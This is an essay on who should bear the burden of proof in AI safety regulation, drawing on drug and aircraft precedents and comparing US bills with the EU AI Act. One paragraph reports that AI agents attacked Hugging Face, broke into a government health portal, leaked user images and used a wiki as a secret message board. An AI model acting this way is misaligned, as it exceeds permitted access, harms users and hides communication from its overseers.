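In 2023, one reader of *Shifting the burden of proof* objected that if developers had to show beyond reasonable doubt that their models were safe, the obvious result would be a ban on AI development, because nobody knew what a proof of safety would look like. The reader thought the requirement would make sense if people already knew that some types of model were safe and wanted developers to use only those. Without that knowledge, officials would probably demand a substitute, which might be a six-thousand-page document that only large companies could produce, or proof of something narrow, such as that a model never prints a racial slur.

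The essay's author answered that the proposal was quite different from a ban. The proposal's wording supports this, since juries convict people beyond reasonable doubt without being certain. But the objection also applies to standards short of certainty if nobody can say what evidence would meet them. The essay admitted that researchers had no concrete answers yet. Its example was a nearly complete understanding of how a model makes its decisions, which nobody has for any large model.

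Another reader preferred the phrase "burden of evidence", expecting that a company would report how much effort it had put into attacking its own model and that it had found no problems. That wording avoids suggesting certainty, but a company could meet the burden with a careless search. The standard has to cover how likely the search was to find a problem if one existed, as with the nets in the lake.

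Developers also fear that a regulator can always ask for one more test. A vague standard does allow this, but it also lets developers dismiss each harmful output as atypical and ask critics for a better example. The remedy for both problems is to state in advance what evidence will be enough, and to let the losing side appeal.

Officials may also abuse or mishandle a power to approve models. In *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, thezvi quotes the objection that requiring prior approval would delay new models, make it harder for new companies to compete and shift power from innovators to regulators. One of the readers in 2023 worried that rigorous rules could hold back a responsible developer and let a less responsible one go first. Rules that bind only some developers have this problem whoever has the burden of proof.

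These reasons suggest a better version of the first argument, without the claim that proof is impossible. Nobody has yet defined a standard that developers could meet and that would reliably separate safe models from dangerous ones. Until somebody does, giving developers the burden of proof would let officials block useful systems arbitrarily, so officials should have to show that a system is dangerous. This argument is persuasive for systems whose failures are limited and reversible, since people can release them, watch what happens and fix the problems. It is much weaker if the first clear evidence of danger could be a catastrophe.

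### Drugs and aircraft

Governments already put the burden of proof on the makers of medicines and aircraft without requiring certainty. Under a 1938 American law, a manufacturer had to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, but could start selling it after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, received an application for thalidomide. She had no proof that the drug was dangerous, but despite the company's complaints she kept telling it that its evidence was incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. Thalidomide was still not on sale in the United States when doctors in Europe and Australia linked it to birth defects in 1961.

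Kelsey did what developers fear a regulator will do, and she was right. The following year, Congress removed the need for such tactics by requiring the FDA to approve a drug before anyone could sell it. The manufacturer already had to supply the evidence, so the main change to the burden was that a drug could no longer go on sale just because officials had done nothing.

The FDA decides whether to approve a drug by weighing its risks against its benefits, without requiring certainty that it is safe. Trials on a few thousand people miss rare side effects, so the agency keeps collecting reports after sales begin.

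Aircraft manufacturers must show that a design meets official requirements before airlines can carry passengers in it. Nobody can test an airliner for a billion hours, so officials also accept analyses of how parts fail, backup systems, and records of how engineers wrote and checked the software.

This arrangement works badly if the manufacturer also judges its own evidence. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) left much of the work of certifying the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing employees. Two of the planes crashed within five months, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. China grounded the plane the day after the second crash, and many other countries soon followed because they wanted evidence that it was safe. The FAA was asking for evidence of danger, so it at first said that it had no basis for grounding the plane, and waited two more days until new evidence suggested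 that the crashes were alike.

The readers in 2023 disagreed about which industry AI regulators should copy. One preferred aviation to drug regulation because the FDA had sometimes kept safe and effective medicines from patients. Another answered that too much caution about aircraft mostly costs money, so few people complain about it, whereas people attack the FDA for being too slow and too quick. The FDA took longer than Britain to authorize a COVID vaccine, and critics said it approved an Alzheimer's drug too easily. AI regulators should expect the same difficulties, since blocking a useful model or allowing a dangerous one could lead to deaths.

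The comparison is limited because a drug has a fixed composition and a stated use, while people use one chatbot for thousands of purposes. In another online exchange, a skeptic pointed out that safety rules for houses, bridges and toys came from decades of experience, mostly after people had seen harm. The other side replied that engineers now try to identify risks before they build anything, and that a company can be liable for ignoring a known danger even if no regulation mentions it. That is a good argument for placing the burden on AI developers. But the lack of similar experience with AI still makes the standard harder to set, because nobody knows how much evidence is enough.

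### Whether developers could meet a modest standard

The argument against release also doesn't require certainty. Suppose a regulator allows a release only if the developer shows that it has at most a one in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. If developers can't show this for the most capable models with present methods, they may not release those models until the methods improve, though weaker models would be unaffected.

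Even this standard may be out of reach. If a company's safety case has a one-in-20 chance of containing a serious mistake, and such a mistake has a one-in-ten chance of leading to a catastrophe, the risk is one in 200, five times the limit. Meeting the limit would require that no more than one safety case in 100 contain a serious mistake. By the 3/n bound, showing that from experience alone would take about 300 similar safety cases, none with a serious mistake, and nobody has written that many for models this capable.

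Some people who study these models think nobody has the risk under control. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* quotes Beth Barnes of METR, who said, speaking as an expert, that experts are not on top of the situation. Events in 2026 support her. According to LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, OpenAI has admitted that, besides attacking Hugging Face, its agents used a German wiki as a secret message board, leaked images belonging to 53 ChatGPT users and broke into a private Australian government health portal. The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all called for slower development.

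None of these incidents was a catastrophe, and we can't infer from them how often a serious mistake would lead to one. Someone who puts that chance at one in 10,000 instead of one in ten will think almost any safety case meets the limit. As with Russell's teapot, the dispute is then about a prior probability that nobody can measure. But if the developer has the burden, it must justify the low figure, and the lack of past catastrophes is a weak reason when the models are new.

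This version of the argument is much stronger than the original, and it may well be right about the most capable models. But it can't apply only to release, because the agents in these incidents were running on unreleased models. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, made a similar point in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026). Unreleased models can leak to adversaries or be misused inside the company, so she suggested assessing each company's most capable models regularly, perhaps every quarter.

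### Who has to show what in current laws and bills

American state laws don't make developers prove that their models are safe. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which rely on published safety frameworks and incident reports. In California, according to Anthropic's endorsement of the law, developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments before deploying powerful new models, and can be fined for breaking their own commitments. IAPP's *A view from DC* reports that Illinois also requires independent audits.

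At the federal level, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe three serious proposals: a revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft SAFE AI Act. These proposals, the bill Anthropic circulated and the European Union's AI Act place the burden differently:

| Law or bill | Who has to show what | If they fail to show it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft | The Commerce Department must show a court that a model poses a foreseeable and imminent catastrophic risk | The model stays available |
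| FRONTIER Act, July text | The Commerce Department must show that "adequate evidence" supports an emergency order it has already issued | The order lapses |
| MONITOR Act | The developer must get approval before release | The developer can't release the model |
| EU AI Act | The developer of a model above a computing threshold must show that it does not pose systemic risks | Stricter duties apply |

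Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act both make the government justify blocking a model, but their effects differ greatly. Under Anthropic's draft, people can keep using the model while the department argues its case. Hashim reports that the department must make that case separately from any independent evaluator's findings, and Stanciuc adds that no other agency could suspend the model.

Anthropic had asked for a stronger power in June. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that the company proposed a standard of "significant risk of catastrophic harm", which did not mention imminence. According to Axios, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted the government to be able to act when outside assessments showed unacceptable risks. The change matters because a model may pose a serious risk for months before anyone can show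 that harm is imminent.

In terms of the formula above, Nathan Calvin objects that the draft requires the court to count D, the harm of blocking the model, but not to count H, the harm of leaving it available. The draft allows blocking only when H is large, so the judge could hardly ignore H, but it doesn't require the judge to compare H with D. The best defense of the draft is that a court can stop officials from punishing a company they dislike. Hashim thinks fear of such punishment explains the draft, since the executive branch had already targeted Anthropic.

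Under the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives bill, the Commerce Secretary could order a model suspended for up to 45 days on a preliminary determination alone. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would then have "the burden of justifying the order" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). But the bill doesn't define "adequate evidence", and the Secretary would decide the outcome of the hearing after running it or choosing an official to run it. Except on constitutional claims, courts could not review the order until the Secretary made it final, and could then overturn it only on grounds such as arbitrariness or illegality.

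The same text sets a broader standard for routine assessments. A licensed verifier would examine whether a developer's precautions ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is close to comparing the two sides of the formula. An unfavorable report would not by itself block the model. The verifier would also bear a burden. If a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, it could lose its license unless it showed that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy.

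Hashim and colleagues say the revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would have the government set standards and place its own evaluators inside companies to test models before internal or public use, but most of it would take effect only after 18 months. The MONITOR Act puts the burden most clearly on developers, and Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. In June, Axios noted that the government was able and willing to stop a leading model from spreading, but had no clear answer about what evidence should lead it to do so. Developers therefore have to prove safety without knowing what standard they must meet.

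The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model can pose systemic risks, meaning risks that could affect the whole EU market, if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then assess and reduce those risks, but doesn't need official approval before release. It can follow a voluntary code of practice or show compliance in another adequate way. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the European Commission will focus on checking whether companies that signed the code follow it, and has promised them "increased trust".

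A developer can also try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model, despite its size, does not pose systemic risks. That is a negative, and the Act allows the developer to establish it with "sufficiently substantiated arguments".
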